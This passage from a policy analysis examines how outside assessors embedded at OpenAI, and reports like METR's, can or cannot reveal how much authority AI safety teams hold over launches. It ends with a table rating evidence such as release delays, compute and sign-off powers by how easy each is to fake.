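The rule on staff discussions matters most for judging a safety team's authority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research explaining that it may publish information from these discussions only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The general protocols in OpenAI's announcement include a section on attestation, so the other assessors probably face a similar rule.

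Suppose three engineers tell Apollo that a manager made them abandon a test because a launch was near. Apollo could report this if OpenAI confirmed it or a written message proved it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineers had said. The rule makes sense because an employee may be mistaken or angry. But it is likely to exclude more evidence about authority than about models, because pressure on a safety team often happens in conversation, while a model's misbehaviour is recorded in logs.

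None of the five announced assignments covers who can stop a launch or how often management overrules its safety staff. The published terms do not expressly forbid an assessor from commenting on this, but most of the evidence would be non-public and could be redacted. Charnock and colleagues want much broader access, but even they leave the safety team's authority over releases out of the three areas they consider essential. One of those areas does include whether staff properly escalate and review alerts from monitoring systems, which would show whether a warning leads to action in small cases.

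An assessor could usefully report on launches without revealing trade secrets, even in a single sentence such as "The Safety Advisory Group asked for changes to 6 of the last 20 launches, and management made them in 4." Companies do not publish such claims themselves, so assessors have nothing to verify. Cotra (2026) similarly complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured claims about AI risk in general that others could cleanly confirm or refute.

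Critics think OpenAI has given its assessors too little. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme falls far short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's, which is convincing because it has good reason to make that access sound impressive. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept the pledge, but credits it with voluntarily choosing credible assessors. He is most doubtful about Goodfire, whose assignment looks to him like contract work.

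Assessors need the company's consent to come back, so even unpaid ones may hesitate to write a hostile report. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may commission a one-off review when it expects a good result, and that employees may censor themselves or move awkward discussions to places the assessors can't see. Continuous access, which Anthropic's chief executive has promised, limits a company's ability to choose a favorable time for review, but employees can still withhold information.

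Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cautions that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in real decisions, which is also the central difficulty for a safety team. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises that Apollo's agreement does let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If an assessor reported in 2027 that OpenAI had refused half of its requests, outsiders would learn something about how the company treats unwelcome questions, though it might treat its own safety staff better or worse.

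For Google and Meta, the nearest equivalent so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which also covers Anthropic and OpenAI. The four companies answered METR's questions and gave it access to their best internal models, then approved the non-public information it could disclose. This kind of report can cover companies that rarely have leaks, but each company controls what the public learns.

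### How far to trust each signal

Two sources with the same bias do not corroborate each other well. A second OpenAI post about a delay adds little to the first, and a fifth account from members of the same disbanded team adds less than the second did. The last column of the table therefore lists evidence that would have to come from a different kind of source, or that a company would find hard to invent.

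| Signal | How easy to fake | Likely direction of bias | Best available channel | What would corroborate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release delays | Fairly easy: a company can blame safety for a delay it needed anyway | Company posts make the team look stronger; problems that staff fixed early leave no trace | Company posts that give dates and test results | A launch date set beforehand, the failing scores, and an independent account of who asked for the delay |
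| Reporting lines | Easy on paper | Official charts make the team look stronger; leaks mostly cover upheavals | Leaked memos that the company confirms | A case in which the safety head went to the board and changed a decision |
| Compute | Easy with a broad definition of safety work | Company figures run high; accounts from one team may run low | Assessors with access to usage records, if their assignment covers it | Audited chip-hours that the team requested and received |
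| Sign-off powers | Hard to fake the text, easy to ignore it | Written rules make the team look stronger than it may be | Legally required frameworks | A recorded refusal that management obeyed at real cost |
| Headcount | Easy to inflate, harder to hide a tiny team | Company totals run high; critics' totals run low | Questionnaires with fixed definitions | The number of staff who tested the latest model, and for how many weeks |
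| Senior departures | Hard to fake, easy to misread | News coverage makes the team look weaker; unvested shares and confidentiality hide some discontent | Named former staff who describe specific decisions | Internal documents, and exit rates for comparable researchers |
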